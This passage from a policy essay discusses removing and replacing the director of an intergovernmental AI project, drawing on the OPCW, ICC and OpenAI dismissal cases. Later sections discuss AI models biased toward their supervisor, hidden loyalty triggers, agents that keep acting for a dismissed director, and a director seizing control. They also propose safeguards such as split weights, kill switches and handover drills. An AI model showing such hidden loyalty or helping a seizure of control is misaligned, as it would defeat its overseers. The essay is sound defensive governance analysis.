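When a director is removed for loss of confidence, judges cannot easily rule on whether a government's distrust is justified. The council should instead give specific written reasons at least 14 days before the vote, so that the director can answer them, and the project's inspector should check any factual claims they contain. At the special session on Bustani, the American delegate accused him of abdicating transparency and judgement but said he did not intend to elaborate. The conference's rules required only a 24-hour delay before the vote to look for a consensus.

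The charter should also name the court that hears an appeal. The OPCW spent much of its defence arguing that its director had no right to go to the tribunal. UNESCO had noticed the same gap in its own rules and in 1999 put the tribunal's jurisdiction into its director's contract. In Khan's case, it is again an open question whether a dismissed director can go to the tribunal.

Limiting the remedy to money makes it clear who is in charge of the project, but it lets governments dismiss a director unlawfully and just pay compensation, as happened at the OPCW. Reinstatement is a stronger deterrent, but it is dangerous if it comes late, because staff might not know whose orders to follow, and a director who had been away for a year would return to systems and models they had never seen.

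A faster ruling would remove most of this conflict. Bustani's case took almost exactly a year from complaint to judgment. If a separate bench of judges had to rule within 60 days, and the council could appoint only an acting director during that time, a director who won could return without displacing a permanent successor. These judges should decide only whether the council had followed the charter, since other judges would already have established the facts of any misconduct. The council could then repeat the vote properly if it still wanted the director to leave. Sixty days of uncertainty is a real drawback in a field that moves this fast, but so is a year-long dispute over the director's authority.

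In an emergency, even 14 days could be far too long. If the inspector found that the director was about to copy the model weights, someone would have to act within hours. A small group can act that quickly, but it can also misuse the power. The ICC's executive committee suspended Khan about six weeks before the full membership voted. He said on television that this violated the court's procedures (The Straits Times, *ICC prosecutor Khan says his suspension violated procedures*, 2026).

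A power to suspend the director would be safer if each suspension ended automatically after a short time. The inspector and any three member states could together suspend the director for 72 hours, and only the judges could extend the suspension. Three governments could not do this without the inspector, whose appointment would need the support of at least six states. The governments could still use the 72 hours to push through a decision that the director opposed, so the usual ban on an acting director starting larger training runs should also cover releasing a model.

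### A sample clause

For the council of nine, the charter could say:

1. The Council may dismiss the Director by at least five votes if independent judges, after hearing the Director, have found serious misconduct, a serious breach of duty or lasting incapacity.
2. The Council may dismiss the Director for loss of confidence by at least six votes. It must give written reasons 14 days before the vote, hear the Director's reply, and pay the Director's salary for the rest of the term.
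3. Each member has one vote, except that the Director's home state does not vote. Abstentions and absences do not reduce the number of votes required.
4. If a motion fails, the Council may not vote again on the same facts for six months.
5. The Inspector and any three members may together suspend the Director for 72 hours. Only the judges may extend the suspension.
6. The Director may appeal to a separate bench of judges within 14 days of a dismissal. If the bench finds within 60 days of the appeal that the Council broke this article, the Director returns to office. After that, the bench may award only compensation. The Council may not appoint a successor until the time for appeal has passed or, if the Director appeals, until the bench has ruled or the 60 days have ended.

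The pay in the second paragraph gives a director less reason to cling to the post. A director removed for proven misconduct does not receive it. This exception could tempt a council to allege misconduct to save money, but one salary is trivial in a budget of billions.

For the OPCW, which had 145 members, the equivalent of five votes out of nine is a majority of all members, or 73, and the equivalent of six is two thirds, or 97. No judges had found misconduct, so the United States would have needed 97 votes to dismiss Bustani. It had 48, so he would have kept his post. The six-month ban would also have delayed the second attempt until September, unless the United States had found new facts.

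That would have protected the director's independence, but it might have left the OPCW with a poor manager. It also could not have made the United States pay its contribution. Scott thought the other members could have found ways to operate without American support, though they would have needed to replace more than a fifth of the budget. A removal clause can prevent a minority from voting a director out, but the members also need a financial reserve to resist a government that threatens to stop paying.

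In Khan's case, the result would have depended on the judges. They would have heard the witnesses themselves, so they might have reached a different conclusion from the judges who advised the ICC. If they had found serious misconduct, the 82 votes to remove him would have been more than enough. If they had not, a motion for loss of confidence would have failed by two votes.

Thirty states abstained or did not vote, and a few of them might have supported a motion that did not accuse Khan of misconduct. He could then have appealed, and would have known within 60 days whether he could return.

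## When a dismissal fails: OpenAI in November 2023

A council can follow its removal clause exactly and still fail to remove the director. OpenAI's board had clear legal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023. Almost all the staff then threatened to leave, and the board agreed to rehire him four days later.

### A board with full legal power

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise money. Microsoft had put $13 billion into this arm by 2023, according to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI*. The nonprofit's board still governed the whole organisation. Its members owed their duty to the mission, not to investors, and could dismiss the chief executive at will.

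The board had six members. Three were co-founders who worked at the company: Altman, the board's chair Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and the Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner. These three were independent and held no shares, according to OpenAI's announcement of the dismissal (2023). They and Sutskever removed Altman against Brockman's wishes, according to Fortune (2024). Four votes out of six would have been enough even under CERN's rule, which requires two thirds of all members.

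Sutskever had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He testified on 1 October 2025 that it had not been feasible while most of the board was "obviously friendly" with Altman (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, posted by a LessWrong user). Several members then left in quick succession for unrelated reasons, which is partly why the dismissal became possible.

### From the dismissal to the return

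On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for the board to do its job. It gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned that day, and three others reportedly followed, including the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

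Over the weekend Altman negotiated a possible return, while investors pressed the board to reinstate him. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. By Monday morning Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had announced that Altman and Brockman would join a new research team at Microsoft.

On Monday 20 November the staff published a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Tech Monitor counted signatures from 505 of about 700 employees, including Murati and Sutskever. By the end of the day 747 of 770 (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that Sutskever had said publicly that he "deeply regrets"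 his part in the dismissal. The three independent directors still refused the staff's demands.

Late on Tuesday 21 November they agreed to rehire Altman, and by Wednesday the crisis was over. According to Lessin's *So Where's That New OpenAI Board?*, the deal included a new board, which Altman would not join at first, and an independent review of the old board's allegations. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo kept his, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined him as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary.

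### The board's reasons and Altman's reply

The fullest explanations for the dismissal came from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, another co-founder, sued OpenAI in 2024 for allegedly abandoning its nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in spring 2026. Toner testified by video that there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal. She described a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). McCauley spoke of repeated crises and of a culture in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. She said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

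Sutskever had set out the allegations in a 52-page memo to the three independent directors, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. One allegation was that Altman had misled her about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed approval from the company's deployment safety board, which reviews models before release.

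Altman denies lying to the board. He told the jury that the dismissal resulted from miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He also has a fair complaint about the evidence. Sutskever admitted he had not spoken to several of the people his memo named, because "it didn't occur to me". He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review, or whether Altman had opposed one. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

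Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her testimony is first-hand support for part of the memo, though she had by then founded a competing company. Sutskever did not withdraw his criticism of Altman, even though he still held a stake in OpenAI worth $7 billion and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

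The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct an independent review, and the firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its powers and had described its reasons accurately. But it found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the board had acted in haste, without a full inquiry and without letting him respond. Taylor said the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

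OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the evidence. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, but a finding that Altman should have been dismissed would have called their appointments into question.

WilmerHale also concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety. Murati's evidence about GPT-4 Turbo does not necessarily contradict this, since the board could have worried that Altman was misreporting a safety procedure without thinking the model was dangerous. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that no board should accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was Musk's paid expert and was assuming that Musk's lawyers had their facts right.

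On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, which ended the case before the jury could consider his main claims (Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*). The trial therefore did not settle who was telling the truth. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal (Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026)).

### Poor preparation and communication

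One explanation for the board's failure is that it handled a justified dismissal badly. Nadella, who called the episode "amateur city", told the court that he had no warning, although Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. He agreed that a lack of candour would be grounds to dismiss a chief executive, but said the board "never gave me a specific answer" when he asked what Altman had done.

Sutskever largely agreed. He called the process rushed, blamed the directors' inexperience and said they had received poor legal advice. He also had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way", which proved wrong. McCauley and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup". Employees had only a short public statement to compare with that story.

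The board had also appointed an interim chief executive, Murati, who did not support the dismissal. She had supplied most of the evidence against Altman, and the directors apparently took her complaints as a sign that she wanted him removed. Within three days she had signed the letter demanding his return.

The board had a reason for secrecy. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the board's discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent it using a form of disappearing email because he worried it might leak. Warning Microsoft or the senior managers might well have given Altman time to organise. But this justified secrecy only until the vote, and the board remained vague about its reasons afterwards, when Altman already knew he had been dismissed.

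Better preparation might have changed the result. The directors could have personally questioned the people in the memo, secured the agreement of an interim chief executive and two or three senior managers, and published specific examples within hours of the dismissal. Nadella's testimony suggests that evidence could have mattered to Microsoft, but he is not an impartial witness, since he was explaining under oath why he had sided with a man accused of dishonesty.

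### Staff with shares to sell

Employees also stood to lose money. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, according to Clark, Holmes and Victor in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*. When Altman returned, the sale was going ahead again. The Information reported that the investors would buy up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more, and the deal later went through (Gulf News).

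If employees had sold the whole $1 billion of stock, the 770 of them would have received an average of about $1.3 million each. The amounts surely varied widely, and other investors may have owned some of the stock. Even so, many people were due a large payment within weeks, and it seemed to depend on Sam Altman's job.

Employees may have had reasons other than money for signing the letter. In it, they complained about the process and told the directors that they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", according to DatacenterDynamics' *Majority of OpenAI employees say they'll quit and join Microsoft*. Sutskever said he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed, not because he was worried about his own shares. Employees may also have liked Altman, believed the story of a coup, or not wanted to be among the few who hadn't signed. Even those who doubted Altman had reason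 to sign if they wanted the company to survive.

The board could have reduced the financial pressure by waiting until the sale closed, or by getting the buyers to promise to go ahead under a new chief executive. Waiting would have left Altman in charge for at least another month. Employees would also still have held their unsold shares, whose value depended on the company staying together.

### A partner that could hire everyone

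Threats to resign are more credible when staff have other jobs to go to. OpenAI's staff told the board in their letter that Microsoft had assured all of the company's employees of a job. Within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had reportedly finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could employ them (The American Bazaar). Microsoft also supplied the computing power OpenAI used to train and run its models, so the staff could have continued working together with much the same equipment.

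Without Microsoft, most of them could still have found good jobs in AI. But they would probably have scattered among several companies, and assembling another large computing system would have taken months. Some might have waited to see how Shear performed.

Microsoft's motives were at least partly defensive. Nadella testified that he feared a mass departure, wanted to reassure customers, and hoped to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a company or joining Google or Musk. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. Microsoft also signalled that it would not oppose Altman's return to OpenAI (South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*). Microsoft's offer made it much harder for the board to hold out.

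Microsoft, an investor with no seat on the board, also influenced the settlement, including the choice of directors. Nadella and Altman exchanged messages about possible directors, and Nadella opposed one candidate, Diane Greene, because of her ties to Google, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*.

A clause forbidding Microsoft to recruit OpenAI's staff might have weakened the threat. But Microsoft might not have agreed to it before investing billions, and a Californian court might not have enforced it, because the state strongly protects people's freedom to change jobs. Arranging a second supplier of computing power would have been easier, but would have taken longer than a weekend.

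### A board without outside support

The directors also had no one to support them. A nonprofit has no owners, and its board answered to no members who could have defended the decision. The investors wanted Altman back. After Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors, who owned no part of the company, faced opposition from 97% of its staff.

The directors may have looked for an ally in the rival company Anthropic. Sutskever testified that they held a call with its leaders that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He remembered the other directors as more supportive of the merger than he was, Toner most of all. Toner agreed that there was a call, but replied publicly that she had not arranged it and that he was wrong about the others' support (Marketing AI Institute). The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles.

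Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. She may have been right legally, since the board's duty was to humanity, not the company. But her answer gave people who were about to lose their employer little reason to stay.

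The board kept its legal power throughout. Altman pointed out in court that the outgoing directors had dismissed him, rehired him and appointed their successors, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. He had earlier said on a podcast that the board could legally fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure. Public support from a large funder or a regulator might have persuaded some employees that OpenAI had a future without him.

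The directors resisted the investors all weekend and appointed Shear instead of giving in. They gave way the day after nearly all the staff threatened to go to Microsoft, so that threat, which depended on both the employees and Microsoft, was probably the immediate cause. The board's poor communication probably explains why so few people inside the company took its side.

### OpenAI's board since 2023

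In March 2024 OpenAI's board returned Altman to his seat and elected three new members. It also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she had worried the directors who joined after the crisis lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

In October 2025 OpenAI changed its structure but kept the nonprofit's oversight. Microsoft received about 27% of the for-profit arm, a stake then worth about $135 billion, according to People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*. By May 2026 the nonprofit's board had eight members, including Altman, and all but one also sat on the for-profit arm's board.

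Altman is chief executive of both. Musk's lawyer asked him whether he could fire himself if he stepped out of line, and he eventually answered, "I have no present intent of doing so." The other directors can presumably still outvote him. But nearly all of them now also have a duty to the company whose chief executive they supervise, and they know that after the board dismissed him in 2023, he returned within days and most of the directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

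### The same dismissal in an intergovernmental project

OpenAI is a single, unusual case. Altman was a co-founder of a fast-growing private company whose employees were about to sell shares. From one case, we cannot tell how much the share sale and Microsoft's offer each contributed to his return. Much of the evidence also comes from witnesses in a lawsuit, several of whom had money or a reputation at stake.

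The heads of international organisations have so far been easier to replace. No mass resignation seems to have followed the OPCW's dismissal of Bustani in 2002, for example. But the staff of an AI project, unlike the OPCW's inspectors, would have a private competitor eager to hire all of them, so the project would fall somewhere between OpenAI and the OPCW.

| Source of pressure | OpenAI in 2023 | Intergovernmental AI project |
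|---|---|---|
| Money | Came from investors who wanted Altman back | Comes from the governments that vote on the dismissal |
| Computing power | Belonged to a partner that could use it to employ the staff | Belongs to the project, on sites that need government permits |
| Staff pay | Included shares that employees hoped to sell within weeks | Salaries only, unless a contractor employs the staff |
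| Other employers | Microsoft offered everybody a job | Private laboratories, or one member's national programme |
| Support for the decision | Four directors, then three | At least six governments |

Control of the money and the sites would help the council most. Governments could keep paying the staff and running the data centres during a dispute, and could refuse permits to anyone who tried to rebuild the project elsewhere on their territory. OpenAI's directors had to give in within days or risk having no company, while nine governments could probably survive a walkout of several months. They would still lose ground to private companies during the walkout, and those that cared most about speed might want to settle.

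Employees without shares would have no share sale to protect, but they might find it easier to leave, because they would have no shares to lose and a private laboratory would probably pay more. The project could require three months' notice from people who run essential systems, and pay a bonus to those who stay through a change of director. Neither measure would make an angry researcher work well, but they would give the new leadership time to win people over.

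A staff protest can also be a sign that the council is making a mistake, since employees, unlike delegates, see the director every day. A public letter is a poor way to learn what employees think, because everyone can see who has not signed. The project's inspector could instead hold a secret ballot of the staff within two days of a disputed dismissal and give the result to the council. The ballot should not bind the governments, or the director would have a strong reason to court the staff by neglecting unpopular safety rules.

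If a contractor employed the researchers, as in MacAskill's plan, the project would look much more like OpenAI. The researchers would probably own shares in the contractor, and the contractor could threaten to withdraw all its researchers at once. The contract should therefore let the project hire the researchers directly if the contractor pulls out. Companies would resist this, because it would let governments take their most valuable employees.

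A dismissed director's most dangerous ally would be a powerful member state. If six of the nine governments dismissed the director against American objections, the United States could offer the director and the senior staff a national laboratory, with chips, visas and security clearances. That is more than the jobs and computing power Microsoft could offer in 2023. If the project's main data centres were also in the United States, the other governments would control little except their own contributions.

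The charter could forbid members, for a year after a dismissal, to employ the director or recruit the staff as a group. A member that broke this rule could lose access to the project's models. That penalty might restrain most of the nine, but probably not the country with the strongest AI industry, and the rule would restrict employees who had done nothing wrong. Before voting, the six governments should ask that country privately what it will do if it loses. If it intends to hire the staff, they may do better to negotiate the director's early departure, as ITER's members did with Motojima.

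OpenAI's directors would have considered the 14 days' notice in the proposed removal clause reckless, because it gives the director two weeks to rally the staff. But it also gives the council time to explain its reasons, and nine governments consulting their capitals could hardly keep the plan secret anyway. To make the contest fairer, the charter could let the director respond in public but bar them from campaigning in staff meetings or through the project's internal messages.

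The director of an intergovernmental project also could not make a new council a condition of returning, because governments cannot resign from their seats. Altman testified that he would go back only if the old board left and a new one "would work with me". A director with enough support might ask governments to replace the council's chair or the inspector, though any four governments could keep the inspector in office.

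## Handing over control when a director leaves

OpenAI's board appointed an interim chief executive who did not support the dismissal, and replaced her within days. International organisations have also tended to look for an acting director only after the post was empty. At ITER a deputy took over the same day, while the WTO had nobody in charge for six months. In an AI project, a departing director might still be able to command AI agents or copy the models.

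### Finding an acting director

Bernard Bigot died on 14 May 2022, and ITER announced the same day that his deputy, Eisuke Tada, would take over (ITER, 2022). Tada had been a deputy since 2015 and had worked on the reactor's earliest designs. The council gave him "full powers, responsibilities and authority" until a long-term successor was ready (ITER, 2022). Four months after Bigot's death, the council unanimously appointed Pietro Barabaschi (ITER, 2022).

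The IAEA had three heads in eight days in July 2019. When Yukiya Amano died on 18 July, Mary Alice Hayward, the deputy in charge of management, became acting head, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A week later the board gave the role to Cornel Feruta, Amano's chief coordinator, the IAEA announced. In an AI project, each of those changes would have meant transferring control of the models.

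Feruta then stood for the permanent post. The United States wanted a new director by September and other governments wanted more time, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog to have new chief in place by January* (2019). The board settled on October. More time helps an acting director who is also a candidate, because the voters keep meeting him as head of the agency. Nothing suggests that the board delayed for Feruta's sake, and he lost to Grossi.

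WHO's acting director did not run for the permanent post in 2006. Anders Nordström, who was in charge of general management, took over after WHO's head, Lee Jong-wook, died that May following brain surgery, according to UN News' *Head of UN World Health Organization, Lee Jong-wook, dies aged 61* (2006). In an interview, *Continuity and progress at WHO*, Nordström said he was not a candidate and named an efficient, transparent election as one of his three priorities. WHO's board also sped up the election by waiving the usual six-month nomination process so that members could vote on 9 November, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *WHO speeds up director-general appointment process* (2006).

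The WTO's members could not agree on an interim director-general when Roberto Azevêdo left in August 2020. One of his four deputies, who came from China, Germany, Nigeria and the United States, would normally have stood in. The United States insisted on the American, Alan Wolff, according to Blenkinsop's *WTO fails to agree on interim leader before choosing new chief* (2020). China, Venezuela and Cuba opposed Wolff, and the EU preferred the German deputy, Karl Brauner, according to BusinessLIVE's *Trade officials fail to pick interim head of WTO* (2020). The United States offered to let the two men alternate monthly, but members did not agree to that either.

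All four WTO deputies kept running their own departments (Kanth, 2020, *Tenures of DDGs extended until new DG is selected*). A new director arrived in March 2021. The UN could have a similar vacancy at the start of January 2027.

The ICC's two deputy prosecutors have shared Karim Khan's job since his removal in July 2026. Members did not expect to vote on a successor before the new year, according to The Straits Times' *International Criminal Court faces challenging search for new prosecutor* (2026). Melanie O'Brien, a professor of international law, doubted that many people would want a post that brings automatic US sanctions. This arrangement would suit an AI project less well, because the decision to stop a training run while an intruder is in the network is harder to divide between two deputies than a list of criminal cases.

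### Rules for the interim

CERN's convention lets the council postpone choosing a director and appoint an acting one, with "such powers and responsibilities as the Council may direct" (CERN). The council did this in 1960 after its director, Cornelis Bakker, died in a plane crash on 23 April (Physics Today's *Cornelius J. Bakker* (1960)). At an emergency meeting on 3 May, it named John Adams, who headed one of the accelerator divisions (*J. B. Adams* (1960)). Adams then acted as director for 15 months, according to CERN's *Cornelis Jan Bakker*. The clause is flexible, but it names nobody in advance and sets no time limit. An AI project would need an acting director sooner than the ten days CERN took to name Adams.

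The nine governments should instead agree every year on a list of three people from different countries who have security clearances and are willing to serve. The first available person on the list would take over automatically. If the director died, that would normally be the senior deputy. But if the director was dismissed, the deputy may have helped do whatever the council objected to, so five governments should be able to skip a name.

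Barring acting directors from the permanent post may lead ambitious deputies to refuse a place on the list, and these deputies may be the best people to run the project in a crisis. But the acting director's staff would handle the nominations and prepare the council's papers, and a candidate should not supervise that work.

Tada's full powers suited a construction project whose members were not disputing who should lead it. An acting director of an AI project could not start larger training runs or release a model, and should also be unable to change whose instructions the models follow. If those limits lasted most of a year, the project could lose its place among the leading developers, so the council could approve a particular training run by six votes.

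Nine months is a sensible limit on an acting director's term, allowing six for the selection and up to three for the successor to serve out their notice. If there is still no director by then, the next person on the list would become acting director unless six governments voted to keep the current one. Changing acting directors is disruptive, but without a limit, governments that liked a weak acting director could keep that person indefinitely.

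### What a former director may still control

Dismissing a director does not automatically end the director's access. Besides a personal login, the director may know shared passwords, keep a physical key, or have approved accounts for automated programs. The inspector's list of people and systems with access to the weights is the place to start looking, although anyone planning to keep secret access would try to stay off it.

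AI agents are harder to deal with because they go on working after the person who instructed them has left. An agent that received a task on Monday may still be doing it on Friday, and may have passed parts of it to other agents. The project could make every agent's permissions expire after a day unless an official who still has authority renews them, though some legitimate work would stop whenever an official forgot to do so.

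The director may also have influenced how the models treat instructions. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) tested whether a model favours the person it reports to. They asked eight models how much a fictional company should cut from an investment. In some trials, a cut could help the chief executive reach the profit target for a $250,000 bonus. Every prompt gave the same facts about the investment and told the model to be objective, but the model's stated supervisor varied between the chief executive, the board and an outside auditor.

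Models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget when the bonus was at risk than when it was safe. For models reporting to the auditor, the difference was 4.3 points. The gap between these two groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the gap between the chief executive group and the board and auditor groups combined met it. In a follow-up, models reporting to the chief executive increased their cuts by 12.2 points when the bonus was the chief executive's and by 4.2 points when it was another executive's.

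This is a modest bias in business advice, and three of the eight models showed no significant effect even when they reported to the chief executive. All eight were well behind the best models of late 2026. The experiment did not test whether a model would obey a dismissed boss, but it suggests that the wording of an agent's standing instructions matters. Those instructions should therefore name the office and the council, never the director personally.

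A written rule against favouritism may not be enough. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) found that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them. It quotes Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, in which the company says it does not want Claude "to privilege Anthropic's interests" when deciding how to help users. An AI project would need to test its models for loyalty to the director as well as forbid it.

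So and Imas's method would be a good basis for such a test. Outside testers could give a model identical requests that appear to come from the old director, the acting director and an ordinary employee, and compare its responses. This would miss a loyalty triggered only by a secret phrase. So and Imas cite earlier work showing that developers can train a model to change its behaviour according to context. If the testers suspected a hidden trigger, the project might have to return to an older model whose training records outsiders had checked, and lose months of progress.

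### Whether a director could seize control

*AGI and World Government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, Forethought, 2026) considers a far more serious case, in which AI improves so quickly after the first AGI that whoever built it gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. If the builder were a private company, its AI might answer to the chief executive by default. Even if it answered to the company's governing bodies, the chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it and the largest shareholders, or start ignoring them. Any of these could make the chief executive a dictator in practice.

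They argue that this possibility makes it more desirable for several governments to control the first such project, because the others could resist if one became authoritarian. They do not claim that such a project would be best overall, and they do not discuss the director whom those governments would employ. Some of the danger would remain. A council can be outwitted if it learns about the models mainly from the director. A director who wanted to collude with friendly governments would need three of them, which is enough to block a no-confidence vote when the director's home state cannot vote.

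A director who simply ignored the council would find it harder to succeed, because the member states control the sites, the electricity and the police. MacAskill and Hadshar make a similar point about companies, which a government can monitor and take over by force. This protection works only if the governments notice in time. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that how fast AI would improve after AGI is uncertain. If progress were slower, the council would have longer to react.

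Four safeguards would make a seizure of control harder.

The simplest safeguard is that no one person, including the director, can release or change a model. Every change to the weights, or to the instructions that govern a model's behaviour, would need approval from people in at least two teams who do not report to each other. Waiting for approval would slow every change, including the repair of a flaw that criminals were already exploiting in a released model. Any duty officer should therefore be able to take a model out of service alone. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly proposes that both technical staff and leaders be able to trigger an emergency pause.

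MacAskill's plan for an international project (Forethought) would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founding members, so that unlocking them would require two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree. A director could not unlock a stored copy even with the help of five governments, but any four governments could stop the project from restoring a backup it urgently needed.

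MacAskill would split the weights only "if technically feasible". One difficulty is that a model has to be unlocked to run, so splitting the weights protects stored copies much better than those in daily use. Some chips keep data encrypted everywhere except inside the processor, but the project would then depend on those chips to protect the weights from governments that host the data centres and can take the machines apart.

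The same plan gives the leaders of every founding state access to kill switches for the data centres. Both measures are meant to guard against an attempt by the United States to take over the project. They might work better against a director, who has no army or police force to keep other governments' technicians out of a building. But shutting down the data centres would not recover weights that somebody has already copied.

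Governments could also misuse the switches. If each of nine governments could stop all the work alone, and did so improperly once in ten years, the project would suffer about nine improper stoppages a decade. A government that had just lost a vote would be especially tempted. It would be safer to require three governments to agree to a 24-hour stop and five to extend it, although getting three to agree would delay an emergency stop.

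The fourth safeguard concerns the models themselves. MacAskill's draft treaty includes, as an example of a design rule, that models should not be loyal to any single person or country. The rule doesn't specify whom a model should obey when two people claim to be director, as could happen if a dismissed director called the vote invalid. Models should accept a change of director only from a notice that the council has signed electronically, and should pause any risky task while it is unclear who the director is.

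### From the notice to the successor's first day

The removal clause proposed for the nine states requires written reasons 14 days before a no-confidence vote. During those two weeks the director would know about the vote and still have access to everything, so restrictions on that access have to begin when the reasons are delivered. The charter could require three governments to sponsor the motion, so that one hostile government could not impose the restrictions alone.

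| Time | What happens | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days before the vote | The director receives the reasons. Changes to access rights, model instructions and logs now need the inspector's signature | Inspector, who saves a copy of all three |
| Hours before the vote | The chair tells the acting director and the head of security to stand by | Council's chair |
| The vote | The director hears the result, and the powers of the office pass to the acting director | Chair, in a signed notice |
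| Within 5 minutes | The director loses any power to approve copying, releasing or changing a model | Head of security |
| Within 15 minutes | The director loses control of agents and administrator accounts. Agents working on the director's orders pause | Head of security |
| Within an hour | Remaining logins, keys and building passes stop working. All nine governments and every data centre receive the same message | Inspector, from the logs |
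| Within three hours | Staff receive the council's reasons and meet the acting director | Chair |
| Within two days | Staff vote in the secret ballot on the dismissal | Inspector |
| First month | Outside experts test the models for loyalty to the former director | Expert board |
| Up to day 74 | The director can appeal and perhaps return. The council cannot appoint a successor | Appeal judges |
| About month six | The council chooses a successor | Chair |
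| By month nine | The successor takes office with new credentials, and the acting director's powers end at the same moment | Inspector |

The director's power over the model weights ends first because nobody can undo a release of the weights. Email access can continue until the end of the hour. The director will need documents for an appeal and should be able to get them through the inspector.

Pausing every agent at once could cause an accident if some were repairing a security flaw or managing the cooling. The head of security should keep a short list of essential agents that answer to a duty officer and keep running during a handover. The inspector must check that list beforehand, since it would be a good place to hide an agent loyal to the director.

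Larger training runs, model releases and changes to whom the models obey stay frozen throughout, except for any training run that six governments approve. The freeze also makes it easier for a director who wins an appeal to resume work. A reinstated director should receive new credentials, because someone may have copied the old ones.

The council also needs a plan in case the director survives the vote. According to the Associated Press, some ICC members began discussing what to do next before the final count on Khan, and an official said they had to bring everyone back together whatever the result. If the AI project's director survives, the requirement for extra signatures would end the same day, and the inspector would publish a list of everything the requirement had delayed.

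If the director dies, the timetable starts when a senior official confirms the death. The director's access still has to end within the hour, because somebody else may have their phone. If a government detains the director, as China detained Interpol's president, staff should assume that the government has the director's passwords and change every security procedure the director knew. An ordinary resignation allows a slower handover, but the director should give up control of the model weights on the day they announce their resignation.

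Telling nine governments within an hour is realistic. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence warnings that began in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A system for the nine states would have to be independent of the project's network, which a hostile director might control.

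### Rehearsing the handover

Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends preparing detailed responses to the theft of weights and to attempts to seize power inside a project. She would have a division of the project write them. But the inspector should write the response to a director who seizes power, because a division that reports to the director would be planning against its own superior.

The project should rehearse the handover at least once a year. The director's access should actually end for an hour while the first person on the succession list takes charge. Before the exercise, the inspector could hide a harmless agent that runs on the director's authority and an unlisted account. If either still worked after 15 minutes, the security staff would know what they had missed.

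A rehearsal would expose ordinary faults too. The acting director's clearance might have expired, or a kill switch might stop the main computers but leave a backup site running. Six governments might take most of a day to unlock a stored model, since 9 a.m. in the Netherlands in winter is 3 a.m. in Washington and 9 p.m. in Wellington. The inspector should tell the council how long each step took, and repeat any failed step within a month.

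Cutting off working systems during an exercise can damage a training run, so the first few exercises should use a copy of the control system with no real models attached. The director will also learn the procedure by taking part, which is a reason to change the hidden agent and account every time. An exercise cannot show whether the staff would carry out a dismissal they thought was wrong.
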